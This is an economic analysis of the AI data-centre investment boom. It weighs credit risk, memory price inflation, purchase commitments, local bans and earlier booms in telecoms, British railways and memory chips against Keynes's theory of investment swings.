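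Many data-centre loans are speculative from the start. According to a passage quoted in New Left Review, borrowers usually pay only interest for five to seven years and expect to refinance the whole balance at the end. By then the chips may be worth very little. If a data centre cost 100 and only the building, a third of that cost, keeps its value, a new lender who advances 80% of the remaining value will offer about 27 to replace the original loan of 80. The owner could cover the gap with saved surplus income, but not if it had paid that income out to shareholders.

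Most hyperscalers are far from this position, because they could pay their debts from their older businesses even if AI earned nothing. The weaker borrowers are neoclouds, construction firms and the separate companies that own leased data centres. OpenAI loses money, but it raises much of its cash by selling shares, and shareholders can't demand repayment. Minsky's categories therefore describe the weaker borrowers better than they describe the hyperscalers or OpenAI.

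The evidence on whether lenders have become careless is mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged others. Either the lenders underestimate the risk of AI, or shareholders expect too much from it. In June, 许 reported in *“央行中的央行”拉响AI泡沫警报* that the extra interest companies pay to borrow, compared with governments, was close to its lowest this century. But according to the BIS annual report, insurance against default by AI companies has become more expensive since early 2025, so at least some lenders have noticed the risk.

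Once lenders lose confidence, funding could fall quickly. The BIS official Zhang Tao, quoted by Lichtenberg, expects a correction to unwind faster than past banking crises because hedge funds and private credit funds supply so much of the finance. Lenders seem more likely to stop making new loans quickly than to pull existing ones, because most private credit funds lock in their investors' money for several years. However, some funds for small investors have already had to sell assets to meet withdrawals.

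*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* describes how such a retreat would reinforce itself. If demand falls short of expectations, lenders and shareholders provide less money, AI companies cut capacity, and the suppliers that had invested in them lose sales.

### Telling a race, a credit boom and a change in expectations apart

The AI boom took off in 2024, when interest rates were high and the hyperscalers were still paying mostly with their own cash, so cheap credit probably did not start it. Borrowing became important later and may now be sustaining the boom for longer than the companies' own income would allow.

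If a credit squeeze ends the boom, spending should fall first at neoclouds and on leased projects, after lenders have raised interest rates or refused to renew loans. Microsoft, whose free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter, should keep spending. If the boom ends because expectations collapse, as Keynes predicted, companies with plenty of cash should cut spending at about the same time as those in debt. Prices in new five-year computing contracts should also fall before borrowing costs jump.

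Competition is harder to identify as a cause, because companies also spend heavily when they are confident. The early record only partly supports it, since Microsoft's rivals did not match its large increase in spending in 2023. They were already competing with Microsoft then, so something else must have changed by 2024, perhaps their view of how large the market would be.

A rival's withdrawal would better show whether companies are competing or copying each other's optimism. In the five-firm contest over a $400 billion market, each firm spends $64 billion. If one drops out for reasons of its own, such as a lawsuit or debt problems, the remaining four each raise their spending to $75 billion because each has more to win. Total spending falls only from $320 billion to $300 billion. If the companies are copying each other's optimism instead, the others should become more cautious after one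 leaves. Microsoft's cut in October was too small to test this.

Internal forecasts would provide more direct evidence. If a bust comes and board papers show that Meta expected low returns but feared losing its place to Google, that would suggest competition drove the over-investment. Forecasts of high returns on every data centre would instead support Keynes's explanation, that expectations were too optimistic.

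Competition, borrowing and changing expectations can also work together. In the BIS model, the boom turns into a bust only if revenue disappoints, and a change in expectations could be that disappointment even if AI sales are still growing. The change in expectations would then determine when spending falls, and competition and debt would determine how far. A company that has borrowed to overbuild and keep up with its rivals can absorb only a much smaller mistake about future demand than one that has neither overbuilt nor borrowed.

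## Shortages, long orders and political limits

Companies sometimes spend more or less on data centres in a given year than they want to. In a boom, suppliers may be unable to deliver everything companies order, and after confidence falls, companies may still have to pay for earlier orders. Keynes allowed for part of this, since heavy ordering raises the supply price of equipment in his theory, but some equipment now has a waiting list as well as a high price.

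Suppose a company orders 100 servers a year and its supplier can deliver only 80. In the third year the company loses confidence and halves its new orders, but it cannot cancel the old ones.

| Year | New orders | Deliveries | Waiting list at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Spending stays the same in the year when orders halve, then drops by a quarter the year after. A test of Keynes's theory that used only spending figures would therefore date the change in expectations a year late. The waiting list can also hide growing optimism, because the company would still have received 80 servers in year two if it had ordered 150.

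### What is in short supply

In April 2026, Microsoft told analysts it expected to be short of capacity through at least the end of the year. *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race* (Davison, 2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData thought demand exceeded the supply of chips, memory and power. The International Energy Agency also lists chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), power equipment and slow grid connections as constraints, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The agency says planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that some will never be built.

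Prices are better evidence of shortages than general statements, and the evidence is clearest for memory. AI servers need DRAM (working memory), flash storage, and high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of DRAM that sits next to the processor. TrendForce estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about 270% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Prices of data-centre storage drives have risen similarly.

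Most of the rise came early in the year, with server DRAM prices up 93–98% in the first quarter and TrendForce forecasting a rise of only 3–8% in the fourth. The latest version of high-bandwidth memory held its price in 2026, but TrendForce expects high-bandwidth memory to cost 70–140% more in 2027. It also expects the supply of server and high-bandwidth memory to grow by 27% that year, while the large cloud companies' capital spending grows by 50%. Unless the companies put less memory in each server, much of the extra money will go on higher prices or on things other than servers.

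The evidence on AI chips is less direct. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment in the June quarter, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. The fall could mean that the operators are spending a larger share of their budgets on memory and buildings, or that Google and Amazon are using more of their own chips, so it does not show that Nvidia's chips have become easy to get.

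### How much of the growth is inflation

Amazon raised its planned 2026 capital spending by $20 billion in July, and the only reason it gave was the price of memory (Chen 2026, *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*). Microsoft said in April that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the roughly $190 billion it then planned to spend in 2026.

Amazon's total spending is due to rise by about $88 billion in 2026, and memory prices account for about 23% of that increase. Microsoft spent about $118 billion in 2025, including finance leases. Its April plan would raise that by $72 billion, with component prices accounting for about 35% of the increase.

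If higher prices account for roughly a quarter to a third of spending growth at all five hyperscalers, they explain roughly $100–130 billion of the increase from about $410 billion in 2025 to $800 billion in 2026. Without them, spending would have grown by about two thirds instead of nearly doubling. The $100–130 billion estimate is more likely too low than too high. Amazon's $20 billion covers only the increase since its previous forecast, which may already have allowed for some inflation, and Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it used for comparison.

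TrendForce's figures imply far more inflation. Its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. By its price estimates, server DRAM cost roughly four times as much on average in 2026 as in 2025. If all the memory the companies bought rose in price that much, higher prices would explain about 70% of the growth in their spending.

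That is too high, partly because the price of the latest high-bandwidth memory did not change during the year. The 68% figure is also hard to believe, because Microsoft spends at least a quarter of its money on buildings and other long-lived assets. A similar company that spent 68% on memory would have at most 7% left for processors and networking.

Another rough check is the number of AI servers shipped, which TrendForce expects to rise 31% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Spending is growing much faster, but some of the higher cost per server pays for better equipment, since a 2026 server usually does more work than a 2025 one.

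Component price inflation makes a bust harder to recognise from spending alone. If prices fell back to their earlier level, spending would drop by $100–130 billion, or 13–16% of the 2026 total, even if the companies bought as much equipment as before. That is more than half of the fall that counts as a bust.

### What the companies have already ordered

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $130.5 billion of the $152 billion is for data-centre and energy leases, and that some of the payments fall due after 2031. The purchase commitments had almost tripled in six months. They stood at $811 billion at the end of June, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier, according to *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026),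 from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

Alphabet's $811 billion of commitments covers chips, data centres and electricity, but also inventory to sell to customers and rights to show videos, so the total is not a measure of future capital spending. Only about $200.7 billion was due within a year, but that is close to Alphabet's entire capital budget for 2026. A sudden loss of confidence would therefore probably have a limited effect on its spending in the first year.

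Figures for the other companies are less reliable. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) gave a total in August that included Apple's $57 billion. *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion by the end of October, including over $800 billion from Meta. An AI system wrote that article from other companies' data, so its totals need checking against the filings. If they are right, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed over $1 trillion, and the five companies have promised nearly four times what they will spend in 2026.

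### Which orders a company can get out of

In July, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, replied that most of the money goes on processors, which arrive fairly soon after the company orders them. If demand changes, she said, "you just slow down what is, in fact, the largest component" (Microsoft (2026), transcript of the July earnings call). She added that Microsoft could delay much of its construction, or put chips into finished buildings more gradually.

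If Hood is right, spending could fall faster than one would expect from the $3 trillion. But her answer applies better to equipment Microsoft has not yet ordered than to equipment it has promised to buy. A chip-maker with a long waiting list may let one customer cancel because another will take the chips. Once the list is gone, it has a strong reason to enforce its contracts. The companies may therefore find orders much harder to cancel in a bust than in a boom.

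A company's choices also depend on what it has bought. It can keep land empty at little cost and resell electricity if there is local demand. It can also resell chips, but in a bust probably only at a low price. A company that has signed a lease must look for an exit clause or a subtenant.

Guarantees, by contrast, cost the most in a bust. Rijo reports that Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion of payments on other companies' data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those buildings stop paying, Alphabet has to pay instead, when its own AI business may also be doing badly.

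The easiest way to cut spending is to let a contract expire. Bloomberg and CNBC reported in early November that Microsoft was reviewing which smaller cloud suppliers to keep, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If Microsoft dropped some of them, the fall in spending might show up in the suppliers' accounts before Microsoft's.

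### How Microsoft's forecast fell by $20 billion

Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for 2026 twice, and neither cut reflected weaker confidence in AI. In July the forecast fell from about $190 billion to $175 billion because of an accounting change. Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centres will last from 15 years to 25, which turns many future finance leases into operating leases. It counts finance leases as capital spending but not operating leases, so the total fell although its plans hadn't changed.

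In October the forecast fell to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, against a forecast of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood expected the late capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027 and spending to speed up then, so Microsoft was only postponing the spending (钛媒体, *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*).

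Late deliveries can still result partly from a customer's choice. The neocloud IREN moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February, and partly blamed a customer that had revised its design. IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment in the capacity IREN was supplying. A company could request changes like this to slow down quietly, but nothing suggests that Microsoft was doing so, and its plan to spend more in early 2027 makes it unlikely.

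More of these delays could appear in the results for the end of 2026. By Fitzgerald's figures, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast, up from $51.4 billion in the third. Meta has to spend at least $49 billion, up from $34.9 billion. If suppliers can't deliver that much, both companies will miss their forecasts even if their expectations for AI haven't changed.

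### Does each step take longer than the last?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in AI companies' computing power would soon slow. It reasoned that investors are unsure of the returns, so they will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Instead they pay for perhaps a tenfold one, see what it earns, and then decide on the next. But each larger expansion takes longer to build, so investors wait longer to find out whether it was profitable.

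| Main task | Investment by one AI company | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

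Epoch AI estimated from this that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait, although elsewhere in the article it uses eight months and says four is plausible. It put OpenAI's stock of computing equipment at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the stock would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but with the longer waits it would not do so until about 2035.

Epoch AI gets a date of 2035 by letting the delays accumulate as the scale grows. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little under two tenfold steps, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. The date is therefore quite sensitive to how the delays add up.

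The slowdown has not happened so far. The five hyperscalers' spending grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, and even excluding component inflation it grew at close to the 72% a year that Epoch AI had measured between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's forecast concerns the computing power of a single AI developer, which need not grow at the same rate as the industry's spending, and it is for 2035, so it is too early to reject it. But the claim that investors would wait for results before paying for the next step looks weak, because Alphabet's orders nearly tripled before most of the equipment it bought in 2026 could have earned much.

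The claim about building times has held up better. Companies that order equipment for 2031 presumably expect a queue. Microsoft expects to double its data-centre capacity in two years, which is only about 41% a year, although newer chips do more computing with the same power. Spending is also forecast to grow by 44–50% in 2027, roughly half as fast as in 2026. But companies in a hurry can shorten some of the waits. Microsoft nearly halved the time it takes to get newly delivered chips running in its largest regions, and xAI built its first large data centre in 122 days.

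Longer waits matter for Keynes's theory because they make builders forecast further ahead. The owner of an AI server can concentrate on the next few years, but a company that starts building a memory factory in 2026 may need to guess memory prices in the 2030s. If many companies start factories while prices are four times their old level, the new supply could arrive after demand has weakened, as happened to container lines that ordered ships before 2008.

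### Local votes and proposals for a slowdown

In the November 2026 elections, voters passed measures restricting data centres in 44 places, from Ohio to Nevada, according to a count by Redbud Consulting that Lichtenberg cites. The governors-elect of Texas and Georgia have talked about pausing new projects. In a Pew survey that summer, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area.

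A local ban mainly limits supply. The company has to spend time and money finding another site, but the ban does not change what it expects to earn from a working data centre. Forty-four places with bans are few in a country with over 3,000 counties, so builders can usually go elsewhere. A pause across Texas would be far more serious, because it would also delay spending on equipment, which can't be installed without the buildings.

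National rules on AI development would affect expected earnings more directly. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out one version of pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause, but wants the government to be able to block risky training, and AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

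A 90-day wait would reduce a server's value only slightly. Its owner could probably use it to answer customers' requests in the meantime, and even if it stood idle throughout, it would lose about 5% of a five-year working life.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September, goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development altogether, as Reason reported in November. If it became law, AI developers would need much less computing power for training. The effect on data centres would depend on how much of their work is training. Epoch AI judges that most AI computing goes to something other than frontier AI, which suggests that a good deal of demand would survive. The bill has not passed, but investors who think it might can already lower their forecasts.

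Rules that applied to every company could also weaken the race to build, because a law can restrain them all at once, whereas a private agreement between them would risk breaking competition law.

Rents could help show whether construction is falling because supply is limited or because expectations have dropped. If local bans block new data centres, owners of existing ones can charge more, so rents should rise while construction falls. If the votes have made people expect less from AI, rents on new five-year contracts should fall along with construction. The Nasdaq's steep drop after the election is consistent with both explanations, because chip-makers lose sales either way. Reports in late November conflicted on whether chip rents were rising or falling.

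The votes may have done some of both. A building lasts for decades, and its owner now has to guess what voters and governors will allow for much of that time, with no way to calculate the odds. A company could keep its forecast of AI demand unchanged but have less confidence in it, which on Keynes's account is enough to reduce investment.

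## How earlier investment booms ended

Nobody knows yet how the AI boom will end, so the best test of Keynes's predictions is how earlier booms ended. He expected spending to fall suddenly, interest rate cuts to help little at first, and longer-lasting equipment to prolong the slump.

The American telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the best documented case and one of the most similar to the AI boom. Companies built networks for internet traffic that had not yet arrived, often with borrowed money.

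### What telecoms companies expected

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition just as the internet was spreading. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the telecom boom from 1997 and argue that it makes sense only in light of those changes in regulation and technology. They add that forecasts for the industry became very uncertain and proved very inaccurate.

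The most famous of these forecasts was about internet traffic. UUNET, a network company owned by the telecoms group WorldCom, estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998. Traffic was roughly doubling every year, according to Ferguson's *Reflections on the capital goods overhang* (2001), a speech by the Federal Reserve's vice-chairman. Over three years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by nearly 2,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by eight.

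Stock analysts became more optimistic too. Between 1992 and 2000 they raised their forecasts of long-term earnings growth at telecoms service companies from 8% a year to 15%. At 15%, earnings double in five years, while at 8% they rise by less than half.

Competition also led firms to build more. In *Will Business Investment Bounce Back?*, a speech he gave as a Fed governor, Bernanke (2003) said that many firms apparently believed the company with the biggest network would dominate the market. The number of companies with large long-haul fibre networks, which carry data between cities, rose from three in 1995 to nine by 2000, and some Midwestern cities had as many as twenty.

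*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) reports that 85–95% of the fibre lay unused at the peak of the boom. Much of this spare capacity was sensible, because adding fibre to a trench cost far less than digging the trench again. By Ferguson's rough figures, a mile of fibre cost about $170 and a mile of digging and installation about $125,000, so a company could lay a hundred spare fibres for about 14% more. Companies wasted money mainly by digging so many trenches along the same routes.

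*Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble* (2003), a study by the Joint Economic Committee for the US Congress, describes how rising share prices made managers more optimistic and made it easier to pay for new equipment. Venture capital funds put nearly $98 billion into start-ups outside health care in 2000, up from $18 billion in 1998. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, much as chip-makers now invest in AI developers. WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it went bankrupt in July 2002.

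### How quickly spending fell

The table compares capital spending by American carriers, the companies that run phone, cable and internet networks, with all American business spending on communications equipment. The carrier figures come from the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) by USTelecom, the industry's trade association. The figures for all businesses come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in equipment and software*. The fourth column comes from the bureau's companion series, *Real private fixed investment in equipment and software*, which adjusts for changes in price and quality.

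| Year | Carriers' capital spending ($bn) | Communications equipment ($bn) | Quantity of equipment (2000 = 100) | Fed's policy rate at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | 70.8 | 48 | 5.25% |
| 1998 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 64 | 4.75% |
| 1999 | 91.8 | 98.7 | 77 | 5.5% |
| 2000 | 118.1 | 123.3 | 100 | 6.5% |
| 2001 | 111.5 | 109.1 | 94 | 1.75% |
| 2002 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 76 | 1.25% |
| 2003 | 57.0 | 82.2 | 88 | 1.0% |
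| 2004 | 57.5 | 84.9 | 100 | 2.25% |

Carriers' spending more than doubled in four years and reached about 1.2% of GDP, then fell 52% in three years. The 1.2% figure is a narrower measure than the 1.5% that Wachter and Wachter give for the telecoms boom, and it is close to the American share of AI spending in 2026.

Expectations worsened before spending fell. Technology and telecoms share prices began to slump in the spring of 2000, and analysts started cutting their earnings forecasts for telecoms service companies around mid-year. According to Econbrowser, American imports of telecoms and computing equipment peaked one quarter before investment. By the first quarter of 2001, business spending on communications equipment was falling at an annual rate of more than 30%, after growing about 25% a year in 1999 and 2000.

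Carriers' total spending was slower to fall. It dropped 6% in 2001, 35% in 2002 and 21% in 2003, so it did not meet the definition of a bust until more than a year after the forecasts turned. Keynes did not say how long contracts would hold spending up, but if AI companies cut back in the same way, their spending may decline only mildly in the first full year after their expectations change.

Estimates of how fast telecoms investment fell differ. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a 2004 study for the San Francisco Fed, Doms found that publicly traded telecoms companies cut their capital spending by 25% in 2001, while census figures showed a drop of only 7%. In 2002 the publicly traded companies spent $49 billion, 60% less than in 2000. Official estimates also changed. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2002) put the fall in real spending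 on communications equipment during 2001 at more than 30%, but the figures Doms used two years later put it at 18%.

The order of events at the end of the boom only partly fits Keynes's theory. He expected forecasts to collapse before borrowing costs jumped, but the Fed raised its interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between mid-1999 and May 2000, just before analysts began cutting their forecasts. The Congressional Research Service (2002) concluded that the increase was apparently too severe.

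Higher interest rates probably contributed, but the increase seems too small to explain so large a fall. If telecoms equipment lasted about five years, a rise of 1.75 percentage points in rates would have increased its yearly cost by about 5%. A carrier that owned equipment worth three years of purchases and wanted 5% less of it would have made a one-time cut in orders of about 15% of a year's spending.

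### What the Fed's rate cuts did

The Fed cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% between January and December 2001. In March 2002 Congress let businesses immediately deduct 30% of the cost of most new equipment, including equipment bought since the previous September. Telecom carriers' spending then fell by half in two years.

Ferguson had said in July 2001 that lower short-term rates were unlikely to persuade anyone to build more long-haul fibre. He still expected monetary policy to work through housing, consumer spending and exports.

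Borrowing did not become cheaper for everyone. Long-term rates stayed relatively high through 2001, and the Fed reported that riskier firms paid more to borrow while banks tightened their lending standards. Many telecoms start-ups were risky borrowers, so some may have cut spending because they could not get credit. If so, the Fed's policy rate is a poor measure of the credit conditions they faced. This would fit Keynes's view that lenders' confidence could collapse along with borrowers'.

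A better test is to compare the actual change in investment with the change expected from interest rates, equipment prices and economic growth. The Fed's model estimated the expected change for computers, software and communications equipment together. Doms reports that it predicted growth of 14.7% in 1999, but investment grew 20.5%. For 2001 it predicted a rise of 7.9%, but investment fell 7.8%. Later revisions made the fall smaller, but the model had still predicted a rise.

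Bernanke thought changed expectations were the main explanation for this gap, and he cited Keynes's animal spirits. Analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth for S&P 500 companies had dropped from about 15% a year to less than 12%. Adding these forecasts to a standard model improved its fit substantially, but most of the gap remained. Either analysts' forecasts are a poor measure of what managers expected, or something else, such as bankruptcies and tight credit, caused much of the fall.

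Keynes's claim about total investment was less accurate. Total private fixed investment fell only 4% in current dollars from 2000 to 2002 and passed its 2000 level in 2003, according to DBnomics' *Private fixed investment*. Real business investment fell 12% over roughly the same period, but lower mortgage rates helped keep households buying homes, and sales of new homes reached a record in 2001. The Fed could not revive the industry that had overbuilt, but it kept total investment much steadier than Keynes's theory suggests.

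Business investment still recovered slowly. It normally grows a little more than 8% in the first year of a recovery, but the St. Louis Fed (2003) found that this time it had stayed weak. Possible reasons included surplus equipment, slow economic growth and the approach of war in Iraq. The last two would have delayed spending even without a surplus.

### Which equipment recovered first

If Keynes is right about asset lives, spending on computers should recover before spending on buildings and fibre. Doms gives the change in dollar spending from the end of each year to the end of the next, and the last column combines these changes.

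| Type of investment | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | End of 2003 compared with end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | −23.4% | +8.4% | +25.4% | +4% |
| Software | −9.6% | +2.5% | +10.6% | +2% |
| Communications equipment | −21.1% | −9.8% | +15.2% | −18% |

In April 2003 Bernanke thought that the surplus of high-tech equipment had mostly gone, but that there were probably still too many offices and industrial buildings. Unused fibre took about a decade to absorb, according to Goswami. Keynes's theory predicts that the surpluses would clear in this order.

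Asset life cannot be the whole explanation, because the equipment that sends data through fibre goes out of date about as fast as computers do. The telecoms companies that bought this equipment were in much more trouble than companies that bought computers. Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in technology spending in 2001 and nearly all of it in 2002. Companies in the rest of the economy had less reason to regret their spending. Productivity growth rose after 1995 and stayed high through the bust, which is hard to explain if most companies had wasted their money on computers.

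The recovery also came much sooner in quantities than in dollars. Adjusted for price and quality, American businesses' purchases of communications equipment fell 24% from 2000 to 2002, slightly too little to count as a bust, and were back at their 2000 level in 2004. By then the same quantity cost 31% less, and spending in dollars did not pass its 2000 level until 2015. Carriers' spending has never recovered in dollars. It was $92.6 billion in 2025, according to USTelecom's *Broadband Infrastructure*, or about 0.3% of GDP.

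Fibre shows that rapid growth in demand does not always clear a surplus quickly. If 5–15% of the fibre was in use and traffic doubled every year, companies should have needed the rest within three to four years. The surplus lasted much longer because new transmitting equipment sent far more data through each fibre, so traffic could grow without companies using more fibres.

### British railways in the 1840s

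Goswami compares AI investment, relative to the economy, with Britain's railway mania, but railway investment was a much larger share. Economic historians usually put railway spending at about 7% of British national income in 1847, up from a small fraction of that three years earlier. The five hyperscalers' worldwide spending in 2026 equals 2.4% of American GDP.

Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising for two more years. Parliament had authorised lines that took years to build, and investors who had paid only a deposit on their shares had to keep paying instalments. By 1850 spending had fallen by more than half.

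The Bank of England raised its rate from 2.5% in 1845 to 8% in the financial crisis of October 1847. It had cut the rate to 3% by the end of 1848, but railway spending kept falling. This fits Keynes's view that rate cuts may not revive investment once confidence has collapsed. It is less clear what started the slump. Investors lost confidence in 1845, but the credit crisis came just as construction peaked, so either could have caused the fall.

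Railway spending took well over a decade to return to anything like its peak. This seems to support the prediction about asset lives, but the gap may also have been long because Britain had by then built most of its main lines and did not need to build them again. AI chips are different because their owners have to keep replacing them.

### Pauses in cloud spending and cycles in memory chips

Cloud companies have already slowed their equipment purchases twice. After a surge in 2018, for example, they bought less for several quarters while they put their new capacity to use. Nvidia's data-centre sales were 8–14% lower than a year earlier in three successive quarters of 2019, then 43% higher in the next quarter. The Fed had cut interest rates by 0.75 percentage points from July to October, but a cut that small is unlikely to explain such a large rebound.

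The second pause came in 2023, when Amazon cut its spending by 17%, partly because it had built too many warehouses during the pandemic. Total spending recovered before the Fed began to cut rates.

The pauses in 2019 and 2023 were not busts, and both ended much sooner than the slumps Keynes described. Demand for cloud computing was still growing, and the companies had plenty of cash. The short life of the equipment may have helped too. But the surplus in those years was small compared with what spending of $800 billion a year could create.

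Memory-chip makers have much deeper cycles. Prices rise in a shortage, every maker expands, the new factories open at the same time, and prices collapse. Worldwide sales of memory chips fell by about a third in 2019. In October 2022 the South Korean maker SK Hynix announced that it would cut its investment by more than half the following year. It began expanding again in 2024, when AI companies wanted more high-bandwidth memory and before either the American or the South Korean central bank had cut interest rates.

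These falls were as abrupt as Keynes predicted, and spending followed expected sales much more closely than interest rates. However, Keynes attributed such swings to how little anyone can know about the future, but memory makers have been through many of them and know that a shortage will probably end in a glut. Each may still expand because it would otherwise lose customers to its rivals, or because a factory takes so long to build that nobody can match its capacity to demand. Experience has not prevented these swings, so AI companies may not avoid a bust merely by knowing about the telecoms one.

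### Booms that did not crash

People remember the railway mania and the telecoms boom because they ended badly. Anyone who judges AI by famous booms will therefore overestimate the chance of a bust. It is fairer to choose booms by how fast they grew and then check how many ended in a bust.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for communications equipment go back to 1929. Dollar spending on this equipment grew by at least half within three years in six periods since 1950.

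| Last year of rapid growth | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Fell 12%, then recovered |
| 1957 | Fell 13%, then recovered |
| 1962 | Fell 6%, then recovered |
| 1970 | Roughly flat for two years |
| 1981 | Slower growth, no fall |
| 2000 | Fell 33% in three years |

Only one of the six booms ended in a bust. The most striking of the other five came before 1981. Spending grew 21% a year for five years, about twice as fast as the economy, and reached 0.8% of GDP. The Fed's policy rate meanwhile rose from about 5% to an average of more than 16% in 1981. A recession followed, but spending still rose 6% in 1982 and 2% in 1983. High inflation exaggerates this growth, but the quantity of equipment also more than doubled during the boom and then held steady.

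One in six is a poor estimate of the chance of an AI bust, because the sample is tiny and covers only one kind of equipment. AT&T also dominated the American phone system until 1984, and regulators let it charge enough to earn a return on its network, so it had little reason to race anyone. The one boom that crashed was the one in which many new companies borrowed to compete, and in that respect AI is closer to 2000 than to 1981. The five hyperscalers' spending has also grown about fivefold in three years, much faster than spending grew in any of the six booms.

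A more recent telecom build-out slowed without competition causing a crash. Carriers increased their spending by 19% in 2022, to $102.4 billion, as they laid fibre to homes and built 5G mobile networks. By 2024, spending had fallen 12%. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) blames higher interest rates and caution about capital spending, and says that carriers were using up equipment they had stockpiled during earlier shortages. Spending rose again in 2025. This boom was much smaller than AI's, but it suggests that a return to normal deliveries can by itself cause spending to fall, because companies that fear shortages buy more than they need.

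Selection bias affects theories as well as lists of examples. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fitted their model of herding to the dot-com years, so it can explain how a boom crashes but provides little evidence on how often booms crash. In their model, crashes follow investment in poor technologies, but telecoms companies went bankrupt even though the internet was a good technology.

American spending on communications equipment fell 82% between 1929 and 1933, three years before Keynes published the *General Theory*. It did not regain its 1929 level until 1940, much longer than the three to five years he expected a slump to last.

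The table compares the main cases. GDP shares are for the peak year, and the cloud companies' share is their worldwide spending divided by American GDP.

| Boom | Share of GDP | Start to peak | Fall | Policy rate before and after the peak | Time to regain the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–47 | About 7% | 3 years | More than half in 3 years | Rose from 2.5% to 8%, then cut to 3% | More than 10 years |
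| US communications equipment, 1976–81 | 0.8% | 5 years | None | Rose from 5% to 16%, then cut to 9% | No fall |
| US carriers, 1996–2000 | 1.2% | 4 years | 52% in 3 years | Rose from 4.75% to 6.5%, then cut to 1% | Not regained by 2025 |
| Five cloud companies, 2019–22 | 0.6% | 3 years | 3% in 1 year | Rose from near zero to 5.25–5.5%, cut from late 2024 | 2 years |

Rate cuts did not quickly revive spending in either bust. The evidence that spending falls abruptly is weaker, because expectations changed within months but spending took up to three years to reach its lowest point.

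### Would a surplus of AI chips end sooner?

The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* points out that British trains still use Victorian track and that data still travels through fibre from the dot-com years. Most AI equipment, by contrast, will be obsolete within a few years. On this argument, its owners would lose more in a glut, but the glut would be shorter.

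Suppose a surplus leaves an asset earning nothing for three years before its income returns to normal. At 6% interest, a server that lasts five years loses 63% of its value, while track or a building that lasts thirty years loses only 19%. But a surplus of long-lived assets can last much longer. If it takes ten years to clear, as the fibre surplus did, the thirty-year asset loses 53% of its value, and its owner may end up almost as badly off as the server's owner.

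An excess of short-lived equipment may not disappear quickly because, as Ferguson pointed out in 2001, companies decide when to replace their equipment and can keep old machines longer when they are short of cash. Owners of AI chips can do this easily, since even a low rent covers the chips' electricity. How long the chips last is disputed, but owners are likely to keep them running longest when new ones look like a bad investment.

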